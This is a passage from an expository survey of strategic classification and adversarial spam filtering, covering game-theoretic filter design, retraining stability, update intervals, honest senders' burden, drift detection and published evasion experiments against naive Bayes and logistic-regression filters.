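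The same formula covers all senders, honest or not, but honest senders have little reason to change their messages. With ρ at 4, the modelled response added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, while it added 1.4 words to the average good message and deleted 1.6. With ρ at 1,024, it added and deleted fewer than one word per spam message.

For their main experiment, Brückner and Scheffer used four mail collections of 75,496 to 169,612 messages. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 good messages from the oldest 4,000, and tested it on the rest in date order. They split the later mail in each collection into 20 stretches, which gave 80 comparisons for any two filters. Counting only statistically significant differences, their best game-based filter beat logistic regression, a standard method, in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. On the collection that covered only a few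 months of 2007, most methods did about equally well, probably because the spam had hardly changed.

This experiment used real spam sent later, whereas Dalvi and colleagues simulated the spammer's response. The senders had never seen these filters, so the result shows that anticipating a rational spammer also helps against ordinary change over several years. The advantage shrank as the researchers added training data, so a company with as much labelled mail as Hotmail would gain less from the method than a small office with a few hundred old messages.

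### Publishing the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) kept the same order of moves but allowed far more kinds of cost functions. It was written for lenders and schools as well as mail filters. Its title is now the name for the whole theory of classifiers whose subjects know the rule and change their features, at a cost, to pass it.

The model has two players, called Jury and Contestant. X is the set of possible inputs, such as all messages or all loan applications, and D is a probability distribution that describes how common each one is. The true label h(x) is 1 if x deserves acceptance and −1 if it does not. Jury publishes a classifier f, where f(x) = 1 means "accept" and f(x) = −1 means "reject". Contestant can change x into y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses

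Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. Contestant therefore changes a rejected input only if some y that the classifier accepts costs less than 2 to reach, and then picks the one with the lowest cost. Contestant leaves an input unchanged if the classifier already accepts it. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), so the classifier has to judge the original input correctly from the altered one alone. Hardt and colleagues use the term "strategic maximum" for the highest payoff any published classifier can reach.

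How close a designer can get to that maximum depends on the form of the cost. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

where c₁ assigns a number to the starting point and c₂ assigns one to the end point. Some end point must always be free, so that nobody has to pay for doing nothing. In their example a school favors applicants from homes with many books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, whichever books they are. For spam, the cost is the usefulness that a message loses when the spammer removes, say, a link to malware.

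Separable costs make the designer's task easy. Let s be the lowest value of c₂ among the inputs that the classifier accepts. A subject at x can get in at a cost below 2 exactly when c₁(x) is greater than s − 2. Nothing else about the classifier affects who ends up accepted, so the designer only has to try possible values of s on labelled examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. Hardt and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, this method comes as close as the designer likes to the strategic maximum for any true rule h. By their bound, about 400,000 examples, which a large mail company could easily collect, guarantee accuracy within 10 percentage points of the maximum with 95% confidence.

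Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, computing the strategic maximum to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard for any constant η above 0, where |X| is the size of the population. This holds even if the population is finite, its members are equally common, the designer knows everyone's true label, and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. The result concerns very close approximation in the worst case, and it does not rule out finding a filter that comes within a few points of the best. Hardt and colleagues also gave an algorithm for any cost that is the minimum of several separable costs, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs.

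Hardt and colleagues tested the separable method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam, using 15 features such as the number of links and of followers. They simulated the spammers' responses and compared their classifier with a support vector machine, a standard method that ignores gaming. They also deliberately gave their method a wrong cost function. In one series of tests, the assumed costs pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones, and the true cost included a non-separable term. Their classifier was still more accurate than the standard one, even when spammers could change their reviews only a little. This is some evidence that the method tolerates small errors in the cost function, but they chose the size and form of the errors themselves.

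### A worked example

Suppose a filter gives every message a score. Spam scores are spread evenly between 4 and 10, and legitimate scores between 0 and 4. The filter blocks every message that scores 5 or above. A spammer gains 2 if a message passes and loses 1 for each point they lower its score, so they will lower it by up to 2 points to get it through. Honest senders don't change their scores.

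| Threshold | Spammers' cost per point | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Spammers have not yet responded | 83% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 83% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 83% | 75% |

At first the filter catches the spam that scores between 5 and 10, five-sixths of the total. After spammers respond, the spam that had scored between 5 and 7 falls below the threshold, and the filter catches only half of all spam. A designer who had foreseen this could have set the threshold at 3. The filter would then still catch the five-sixths that originally scored above 5, but it would also block the quarter of legitimate mail that scores between 3 and 4.

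If the cost per point halves, spammers can lower their scores by 4 points. A threshold of 3 then lets through all spam that started below 7, and the catch rate falls back to 50%. To restore the 83% catch rate, the designer has to lower the threshold to 1, which blocks three-quarters of the legitimate mail.

A fixed classifier can therefore remain the best one available if its designer anticipated how spammers would respond and the difficulty of manipulation does not change. It fails if the designer fitted it to data from before spammers adapted, or if manipulation becomes easy. An assessor could look for the first problem at release by testing the filter on mail altered to get past it. The second can arise years later without any change to the filter, and language models may be making manipulation easier for spammers now. The one-round models also assume that the original spam stays the same,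 so they do not cover new kinds of fraud.

A filter can become more dangerous even if it stays optimal. An owner who refuses to block any legitimate mail will set the threshold at 4 whatever the spammers' costs are. That filter catches 67% of spam when a point costs 1 and 33% when a point costs 0.5. It is the owner's best choice in both cases, but twice as much spam gets through in the second. A risk tier is about harm, so proving that a provider could not have built a better filter would not settle whether the filter is in the right tier.

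The result also depends on honest senders doing nothing, but in Hardt and colleagues' model legitimate subjects respond too. Suppose the threshold is 2 and honest senders can also lower their scores at a cost of 1 per point. Spam starts at 4, so a spammer would have to spend at least 2 to pass and does not try. Honest senders between 2 and 4 spend less than 2 and get through, so the filter makes no mistakes.

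Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, proved a general version of this for classifiers that add up weighted features. If everyone faces the same costs, shifting the threshold by

S = β × max(wⱼ/αⱼ)

gives each person exactly the decision that the original classifier would have given on unaltered features. Here β is the value of acceptance, wⱼ is the weight of feature j, αⱼ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit, and "max" picks the feature with the highest ratio. In the example β is 2 and the ratio is 1, which moves the ideal threshold from 4 to 2.

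This accuracy requires half of the honest senders to alter their mail, at an average cost of 0.5 across all honest senders. Companies that send newsletters do rewrite them to suit a filter, but few people do the same with a private letter. The table is therefore the better guide for most mail, and a stricter threshold means more lost messages.

### When the designer misjudges the cost

In all these models the designer knows what manipulation costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, studied a designer who can only estimate the cost and must commit to a single classifier. They proved that whenever the estimate of the features' relative costs is wrong, there is a population that some classifier sorts perfectly under the estimated costs but no better than a coin toss under the true ones.

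That population is a worst case, which they constructed to fit the error, so they also worked out a milder one. In it, two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width. If the centers are four standard deviations apart, their formula gives a correctly designed classifier an accuracy of 98%. If the designer's estimate of how far people can shift their scores is off by one standard deviation, accuracy falls to 92%. If it is off by two, accuracy falls to 75%.

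Deliberately underestimating the cost of manipulation does not solve the problem, because honest people may also need to move. Consider the version of the example where everyone responds and the threshold is 2. If a point costs 2 instead of the assumed 1, honest senders above 3 no longer find it worthwhile to pass, and the filter blocks a quarter of legitimate mail. If a point costs 0.5, a third of the spam gets through.

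Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing a range of plausible costs and designing for the worst one. Their guarantee then holds even if the true cost changes, as long as it stays within the range, and a provider can check after release whether it has. But a wide range may require blocking more legitimate mail. In the version where only spammers respond, a designer who wants to catch 83% of spam at any cost per point between 0.5 and 1 needs a threshold of 1 from the start. While the cost stays at 1, that filter catches all the spam but still blocks 75% of legitimate mail.

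A filter can change the cost of the features it rewards. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) models features that people can buy at prices that depend on demand. When a classifier starts to reward a feature, more people want it and sellers set a price. The trade in hijacked computers fits this pattern because blacklists made clean IP addresses valuable.

Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, added time to the model, so that the current classifier affects the future cost of manipulation in a way the designer can only partly predict. In their example, when colleges stopped requiring standardized tests, demand for test preparation fell and applicants spent more on essay coaching. In their simulations, a designer who took this effect into account accepted slightly worse results in the first stage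 but had lower losses overall, partly because the first classifier raised the cost of later gaming. A designer can therefore influence the cost of manipulation, but the assumption that this cost is fixed is weakest where a filter is widely used and getting around it is worth a lot.

### Keeping the rule secret

Few mail companies publish their filters, so real spammers know less than the spammers in these models. Secrecy might seem to give a fixed classifier extra protection. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, tested this idea for lending. Their lender designs a classifier f on the assumption that everyone knows it, but then keeps it secret. Applicants estimate the rule from the results of people they know and respond to that estimate, f̂ ("f-hat"). The price of opacity is the difference in the error rate:

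price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the error rate of f when applicants respond to their estimate of f, and the second is its error rate when they respond to f itself. A positive price means that secrecy made the lender's decisions less accurate.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants' responses to a classifier using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Keeping the classifier secret added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when each applicant had seen only a few other results, and about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. On artificial data, the added error fell from about 50 points to about 30 and then stopped falling, even though the applicants' estimates of the rule had become very accurate. People who respond to a classifier end up close to its threshold, where a small mistake about the rule can leave them on the wrong side.

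Let E be the group of people whose result depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂. Everyone in E is accepted when the rule is public and rejected when it is secret. They also proved that the price is positive if E's share of the population is more than twice the error rate of f when everyone knows f.

For a lender, many of those people are good customers who did not know what they had to change. In the spam example, where only spammers respond, secrecy would help the filter. Suppose every spammer believes the threshold is 6 when it is 5. Spam between 5 and 6 stays where it is, and spam between 6 and 8 moves to just under 6. The filter blocks all of it, so it catches 83% as before. This fits a remark in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) that strategic behavior harms the classifier only when the person should be rejected. When a qualified person games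 the system and is accepted, the decision is correct.

Secrecy therefore makes more sense for a spam filter than for a credit score, but it does not last, because spammers gradually learn the filter's rule through tracking pixels and test accounts. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) found that in repeated play, hiding the classifier can multiply its worst-case number of mistakes.

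A designer can also reveal part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the designer announces a set of possible classifiers and privately uses one of them. Users are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every classifier in the set. Suppose the designer in the spam example announces that the threshold is between 3 and 5, and uses 5. A cautious spammer at 5 or above would have to get below 3 to be sure of passing. That costs more than 2, so the spammer does nothing. The filter catches 83% of the spam and blocks no legitimate mail.

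Real spammers are unlikely to be so cautious. A loan applicant gets one decision and may want to be certain, but someone who sends a million messages can try three versions and see which one arrives. Hikri and Rosenfeld's setting is closer to lending and hiring, where everyone responds. They found that a vague threshold alone has only a limited effect, while vagueness about the feature weights can do more. The best policy generally lay between full disclosure and full secrecy.

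### Spammers who do not optimize

The models also assume that every spammer finds the best response, which can make a filter worse against spammers who do not adapt. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, every spammer who writes "prize" and "claim" adds "meeting", so the adjusted filter assigns zero probability to a spammer sending the plain version. It therefore delivers a message with only "prize" and "claim". In their experiment this helped, because it reduced the number of legitimate messages blocked. But a real spammer who did not know about the filter could send the original text and get through.

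Such spammers are probably common, since much of the spam in the SpamAssassin tests still matched an old release best. A designer can guard against them by keeping the old filter and blocking a message if either version flags it, although this brings back some of the old false alarms.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proposes replacing the perfectly rational subject with a more realistic one. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the responses that mathematical models predict with those that language models suggest to people who ask for advice. If spammers take such advice, the gap between careless and skilled spammers may narrow, and the best-response assumption would become more accurate.

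Spammers also differ in what they can change. According to *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023), a designer who does not know what each person can change cannot compute the best classifier for a single round and has to learn from how people respond. For a spam filter, that means monitoring it after release.

### Features that are hard to fake

If a fixed classifier fails because its features are easy to manipulate, a designer could rely on features that are harder to change. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies a strong form of this idea, distinguishing causal features, which help bring about the outcome, from spurious ones, which are only correlated with it. For a loan, income may affect whether a person repays, while education may merely reflect a family background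 that also affects repayment. An applicant who raises a spurious feature games the classifier, but one who raises a causal feature becomes more likely to repay.

They proved that, under certain conditions, some classifier that uses only causal features makes no mistakes once applicants have responded, provided that acceptance is worth enough to them. It still makes none if acceptance becomes worth more. This addresses the second way a fixed classifier fails, because easier manipulation has the same effect as a bigger reward. The classifier applies a very strict standard, so people it would otherwise wrongly reject improve until they qualify.

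The conditions are strict. The causal features and one hidden factor must completely determine the outcome, improving a feature must never make the outcome worse, and enough improvement must be able to outweigh the hidden factor for everyone. When these conditions fail, ignoring the spurious features can reduce accuracy, because those features carry some information about the outcome.

In Shrivastava and colleagues' formula, the size of the shift S depends only on the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because people change whichever feature raises their score at the lowest cost. Adding a hard-to-fake feature to a filter is therefore not enough to reduce the shift. Suppose a filter gives equal weight to a sender's record and to the wording of the message. Improving the score by one point costs 4 through the record and 0.5 through the wording. A spammer with 2 to gain can improve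 the score by up to 4 points by rewording alone, the same as if the filter ignored the record. The record protects the filter only if the designer also reduces the weight of the wording, and the filter then loses information that the wording gave about ordinary spam.

In email fraud, the most important feature may not be in the message. A fake invoice is fraudulent because the bank account belongs to someone other than the supplier, and the fraudster cannot change that without giving up the money. A filter that reads only the text cannot determine who owns the account at any threshold setting, because an honest supplier who has changed banks would send a very similar message. An accounts clerk can check by phoning the supplier on a known number.

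## Theory of repeated rounds, and how fast a defender must update

In a single-round model, the game ends once spammers have responded to the filter. In practice, the provider then retrains the filter on the disguised spam, and the spammers respond again. If this exchange eventually settles, an assessment made at that point would stay valid; otherwise, the harm depends on how quickly the provider updates the filter.

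### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Fraud detection is another of their examples, because fraudsters adapt to whatever system is in place. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from strategic classification mainly in making no assumption about what people want. It assumes only a limit on how far the data move when the model changes.

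Let θ stand for a filter's parameters, such as its word weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of mail that arrives once the provider deploys θ. D is ε-sensitive if, for any two filters θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the messages in one distribution to turn it into the other. If ε is 0, spammers ignore the filter. Retraining picks the filter with the lowest average loss ℓ on the mail that the last filter attracted:

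θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over messages z from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a filter that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here γ measures strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. β measures smoothness, meaning that the slope of the loss changes by at most β per unit change in the filter or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to a thousandth, but if it is 0.9, the same cut can take 66. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1.

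For example, suppose a filter stores only an estimate of the average number of links in a spam message. A higher estimate makes the filter stricter about links, so spammers use fewer, and the true average is 12 − 0.5 × the estimate. With a squared-error loss, γ/β is 1 and the sensitivity is 0.5. Starting from 12, retraining gives 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, and converges to 8. If spammers respond twice as strongly, the average is 12 minus the estimate, the sensitivity is 1, and retraining alternates between 12 and 0 forever.

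Perdomo and colleagues showed that the condition cannot be loosened in general, because for any sensitivity of γ/β or more, there is a case in which retraining never settles. Retraining can also fail to settle if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth. They also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained on 18,357 credit records while applicants adjusted three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds at small sensitivities and failed to settle at large ones. Only one of the sensitivities they tried, 0.01, met the condition, so retraining can settle even when the theorem does not guarantee it.

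### A threshold that never settles

A filter that blocks everything above a threshold may not meet these conditions, because a tiny change in a message's score can reverse the decision. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that cutoffs often cause jumps in the data. In Wisconsin schools, for example, students on either side of a cutoff for extra help had very different chances of graduating.

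In the earlier example, spam scores between 4 and 10, good mail scores between 0 and 4, and spammers can lower their scores by up to 2 points. Suppose there is as much spam as good mail, and each retraining picks the threshold that makes the fewest errors on the latest mail.

With the threshold at 4, the spammers who started between 4 and 6 move just below 4. The provider retrains and lowers the threshold by a tenth of a point, which blocks all that spam and very little good mail. The spammers then move just below the new threshold. This continues until the threshold reaches about 3.2, where the filter blocks a fifth of good mail. Letting the disguised spam through now causes fewer errors than blocking it, so retraining returns the threshold to 4 and the cycle starts again.

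Once spammers have responded, a filter whose threshold stays at 4 misses a third of the spam and blocks no good mail. At 3.2 the filter misses a fifth of the spam and blocks a fifth of the good mail, which is more errors in total. But each time the provider lowers the threshold, the new filter catches all the spam until the spammers respond. Retraining helps in this example only if the provider retrains faster than the spammers respond.

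### Regret when spammers respond

Regret is the number of errors a provider made beyond those of the best single filter in hindsight. External regret is calculated from each alternative filter's errors on the mail that actually arrived, while Stackelberg regret uses that filter's errors on the mail that senders would have written if the provider had used it.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) proved in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* that these two measures can conflict. Their example has four kinds of message and two possible filters, here called A and B.

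| Mail | Errors by filter A | Errors by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Senders adapted to A | 20% | 5% |
| Senders adapted to B | 90% | 25% |

Filter A is better than filter B, because it makes 20% errors once senders have adapted to it, while B makes 25% once they have adapted to B. But a provider that uses A and tests B on stored mail will find only 5% errors and switch. Senders then adapt to B, and its errors rise to 25%. When the provider tests A on the new stored mail, it finds 90% errors and keeps B. In this case, any method that keeps regret low on stored mail has high regret once senders' adaptation is counted, and vice versa.

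B is a stable point, even though A is better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a provider collects there never contradict its choice. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the loss is strongly convex, a stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of the best model, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

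Chen and colleagues also gave an algorithm that keeps Stackelberg regret low. It assumes that senders can alter a message only up to a known distance, and that the provider learns the true label of every message afterwards. The provider can then work out how well many of the filters it did not use would have performed. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows with the square root of the number of messages, so the extra errors per message shrink over time. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* points out that the bound depends on the data and in bad cases can grow as fast as the number of messages. A real mail provider also doesn't learn the labels of most of the spam it misses.

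### Randomized filters

If no single filter is stable, a provider can choose among several at random. Farina and Perdomo report a recent proof that finding one stable model is PPAD-hard when the sensitivity is too high, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They showed that a provider can avoid this problem by running any learning method with low external regret, keeping every version it produces, and picking one at random. This mixture is close to stable however spammers respond, because no single filter would do much better on the mail that arrives under the mixture.

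The mixture can still make many errors. In Chen and colleagues' example, a provider that always uses B has low external regret, so Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies to it, yet it does worse than one that always uses A.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* uses randomness to learn what messages look like before senders disguise them. With a small probability, the provider announces that it will accept the next message whatever it contains, so the sender has no reason to disguise it. Otherwise, the provider applies a rule picked at random from the candidates that have made no mistakes on messages sent after such announcements. With 1,000 candidate rules and a million messages, it would make the announcement about 0.3% of the time.

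The advantage of randomizing fades as messages accumulate. Let d measure how hard the right rule is to learn, and let Δ be the largest number of versions a sender can make of one message. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 10 and Δ = 100, a randomized method can keep its expected mistakes to about 680 over 10,000 messages, while a sender can force a method without randomness to make about 1,000. Beyond 100,000 messages, which a large mail service handles very quickly, no method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 mistakes.

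These guarantees also require senders to know which rule the provider has drawn before they respond. If senders know only the odds of each rule, the provider's regret may grow in proportion to the number of messages. Spammers normally don't see which rule was drawn, so the guarantees don't carry over directly to email.

### Who leads

In the models so far, spammers respond fully to each filter before the provider changes it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* and found that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can work out the best way past it, so the provider leads and the spammers follow. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a message will mostly face filters already trained on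 it. The spammer then in effect leads, and its best plan is to choose messages that will still get through after retraining.

Following can be better for both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a company predicts an outcome from features that people can shift by up to 2 units. If the company follows instead of leading, its error beyond unavoidable noise falls from 0.4 to 0.25 in suitable units, and people's average gain in predicted score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If people can shift their features by at most 1 unit, the order makes no difference.

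These results assume that one side adapts much faster than the other and that the provider knows how fast the other side adapts. Hotmail came close to meeting these conditions in the mid-2000s, when spammers adapted within a week and its engineers could train a new filter in about an hour. An office that never updates its filter leads even if it did not choose to. Fast retraining also gives spammers a reason to send messages that are hard to tell from real mail no matter how often the provider retrains, such as the fake supplier messages described earlier.

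### The update interval

The following example is illustrative. A filter misses 2% of spam right after each update, and its miss rate rises by one percentage point a day until the next one. Its average miss rate is

average = 2 + (days between updates)/2

| Time between updates | Average miss rate | Miss rate just before an update | Missed in 28 days, at 1,000 spam messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
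| 1 day | 2.5% | 3% | 700 |
| 7 days | 5.5% | 9% | 1,540 |
| 28 days | 16% | 30% | 4,480 |

All three rows describe the same software with the same intended purpose, so all three would have the same risk tier. But the office that updates every 28 days receives almost three times as much spam as the one that updates weekly. A tier assigned at release does not record the update interval or how fast spammers adapt. If the miss rate rose by two points a day instead, the provider would have to update every three and a half days to keep the average miss rate at 5.5%.

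Real miss rates are unlikely to rise in a straight line. Spammers may take days to notice a new filter and then get past it quickly, or the miss rate may level off once the filter catches only careless spammers. An update may also fail to bring the rate back to 2%, for instance if the new spam looks like legitimate mail.

The same example shows why a provider might update too rarely. Suppose each update costs €245 and each missed message costs €1 on average. An extra percentage point means 10 more missed messages a day, so the daily cost with T days between updates is

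245/T + 10 × (2 + T/2)

This is lowest when T is 7 days. If the provider bears only a quarter of the losses, its own costs are lowest at 14 days. If it bears a sixteenth, they are lowest at 28 days, with an average miss rate of 16%. A provider that minimizes its own costs can therefore leave its users with far more spam than is worthwhile overall.

### What keeping up costs honest people

Stricter filters also impose costs on people who send good mail. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the social burden of a classifier f:

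B₊(f) = the average, over people who deserve acceptance, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted

The measure counts this cost even for people who would not incur it. In the spam example, with a cost of 1 per point, the average burden is 0 at a threshold of 4, 0.125 at a threshold of 3, and 0.5 at a threshold of 2.

Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that is more accurate against strategic subjects than the best non-strategic one also imposes a higher social burden. They suggest that institutions should often choose a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate once people game it. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, because people take time to learn how to beat a new classifier.

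Raising a threshold can burden some honest people more than others. In a study of 301,536 credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so raising the threshold increased the extra burden on creditworthy Black borrowers. The study also gives the example of grammatical errors on a job application, which may suggest carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. A filter that treats clumsy English as a sign of spam could similarly penalize honest foreign senders.

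Designers can reduce the gap in burden between groups. In a test on income data, *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) assumed that African-American people needed twice as much effort as white people to change the same feature. An ordinary classifier produced a burden gap of 2.23, and a classifier designed to limit the gap brought it close to zero. Accepting both groups at nearly equal rates did not remove the gap. A mail provider would first need to know which senders find it harder to change their features, and it usually has no such data.

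### Telling adaptation from ordinary drift

Fawcett's data showed that spam also follows news and fashion, so a rising miss rate does not prove that spammers are adapting to the filter. Researchers call any change over time in the data that a classifier receives concept drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three marks of drift caused by adversaries: it affects only the malicious class, it depends on the classifier in use, and the attackers always intend it to make that classifier fail. Attackers may also try to hide the drift from detectors.

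In practice, these marks are hard to check. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors cannot separate changes that a model causes from other changes. Their alternative is a kind of controlled experiment that replaces the model's predictions for some incoming items with an arbitrary pattern and regularly reverses the pattern. If similar items then become more or less common depending on the label they received, the predictions are probably causing the change. In simulations, the method's false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 20%, and it became less sensitive as the real model handled more of the items. A mail provider that used it would have to deliver some spam and block some good mail on purpose.

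Frequent updates can hide the problem further. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau et al., 2026) studied a classifier that updates itself continuously while a separate detector watches its error rate. The classifier's small updates removed 98.6% of the extra errors after a change in the data, often before the detector had enough evidence to raise an alarm. When the error rate rose by less than 12 percentage points, the detectors tested could not find the change without exceeding the limit on false alarms.

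Detectors can also lead a defender to the wrong remedy. A sudden wave of spam for a new product changes the mix of messages, while spammers who start using the word "meeting" change what that word indicates. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, showed that error-based detectors treat every alarm as a change in what the features mean, while input-based detectors can report only a change in the mix. Retraining when only the mix has changed wastes labelled data and can make the classifier's probabilities less reliable.

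Simulations in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) provide some evidence that drifts with different causes produce distinct patterns in the data and affect accuracy differently. But the simulated streams had a known causal structure, whereas a provider has to infer it from mail in which several causes act at once.

Whether spam changes through ordinary drift or deliberate evasion matters less for measuring harm than for deciding what to do. A recipient loses the same amount of money to a fraud that gets through either way. If the change is drift, spam will keep changing at the same pace however often the provider updates, and the interval formula applies as it stands. If spammers are adapting to the filter, a new one may prompt them to change sooner, or may make evasion so expensive that some give up. The daily rise in the miss rate then depends on the update schedule, so a provider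 cannot safely use the rise it measured under monthly updates to predict the results of weekly updates.

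## Experiments with adversaries who adapt

Most of the game-theory models assume that spammers know how the filter works or soon figure it out. Real spammers have to learn by trial and error, and each attempt takes time and may expose them. Since 2005, researchers have measured how many tries an attacker needs and how much worse the filter performs after those tries. These experiments are adaptive tests, in which the attacker may study the defense and change tactics. Most published accuracy figures come from fixed tests, which replay a set list of messages or attacks.

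### Learning a filter by sending it mail

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how a spammer could get one message past a filter by changing as few words of the original spam as possible, without seeing the filter's rules. Their filter, like naive Bayes, adds up one weight per word and compares the total with a threshold. The spammer can send any message to a test account, see whether it arrives, and try again.

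Lowd and Meek's method starts from an innocent message that the filter accepts and changes it step by step toward the spam. Each step reduces the number of differences between the two messages by one, either by undoing a difference or by replacing two with one, and the filter must still accept the result. They proved that when no further step works, the message differs from the original spam by at most twice the smallest possible number of words. They also proved that working out which words count for or against a message is NP-hard, but a spammer can use this method to beat the filter without learning its weights.

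They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression that fits all the word weights together. The simulated spammer could change any of 23,000 dictionary words. In the median run, it beat naive Bayes by changing 23 words, after 261,000 test messages, and maximum entropy by changing 10 words, after 119,000. With only the 1,000 most common words to choose from, it needed 34 changes and 25,000 test messages for naive Bayes, and 12 changes and 10,000 test messages for maximum entropy. Spammers who could send tens of millions of messages within an hour could run this many tests.

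The method failed in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, where the spammer never found a word that changed the verdict. The spammer could edit only the body of the message, and in these runs features outside the body probably decided the outcome.

### Padding spam with innocent words

A spammer sending a million messages would prefer one list of words that works for most of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of all blocked spam through the same two kinds of filter. The table gives the number of test messages in brackets.

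| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Does not work | Does not work |
| By comparing ordinary English with published spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| By testing until enough good words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| By testing to find the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already padded so much mail with them. The figures of 112 and 149 words are best cases, because a spammer who gets no feedback cannot tell which source of words to use. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735 words.

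On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes when both blocked the same share of good mail. But it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who could test it needed only about a third as many words to get a message past it as with naive Bayes. A buyer who compared the two on a fixed test would have chosen the one that was easier to defeat.

Both filters blocked 10% of good mail, partly because volunteers had mislabelled some messages. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a rate of 5%, the filters became more vulnerable. A commercial filter has to block far less good mail than that, so it might be even easier to beat.

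Whether testing a filter is worthwhile for a spammer depends on how many mailboxes it protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. A small office with its own specially trained filter has some protection because it is a poor target. It has less if it uses a standard filter with standard settings, since a spammer can test a copy.

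Retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. They padded the spam in a sample of 5,000 messages, added the sample to the training data with extra weight, and retrained both filters. Padding had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. But the simulated spammer kept using the old word lists, so the experiment did not test Lowd and Meek's assumption that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

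### People trying to beat a filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, used people instead of a simulated spammer. They hired 265 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rewrote a spam or phishing message to get past a hidden naive Bayes filter while keeping it close to the original. Participants had 20 tries per task, learned the result after each one, and earned between $1 and $5 depending on their best score.

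For some tasks, the researchers reversed the filter's verdict at random 10% of the time. The filter blocked 77% of submissions without this noise and 82% with it. On a scale from 10 to 100, the average score was 26.9 without noise and 20.3 with it. Participants got better at evasion with practice in both conditions, but more slowly with noise. Each false verdict raised the odds of failure on later tries by about half.

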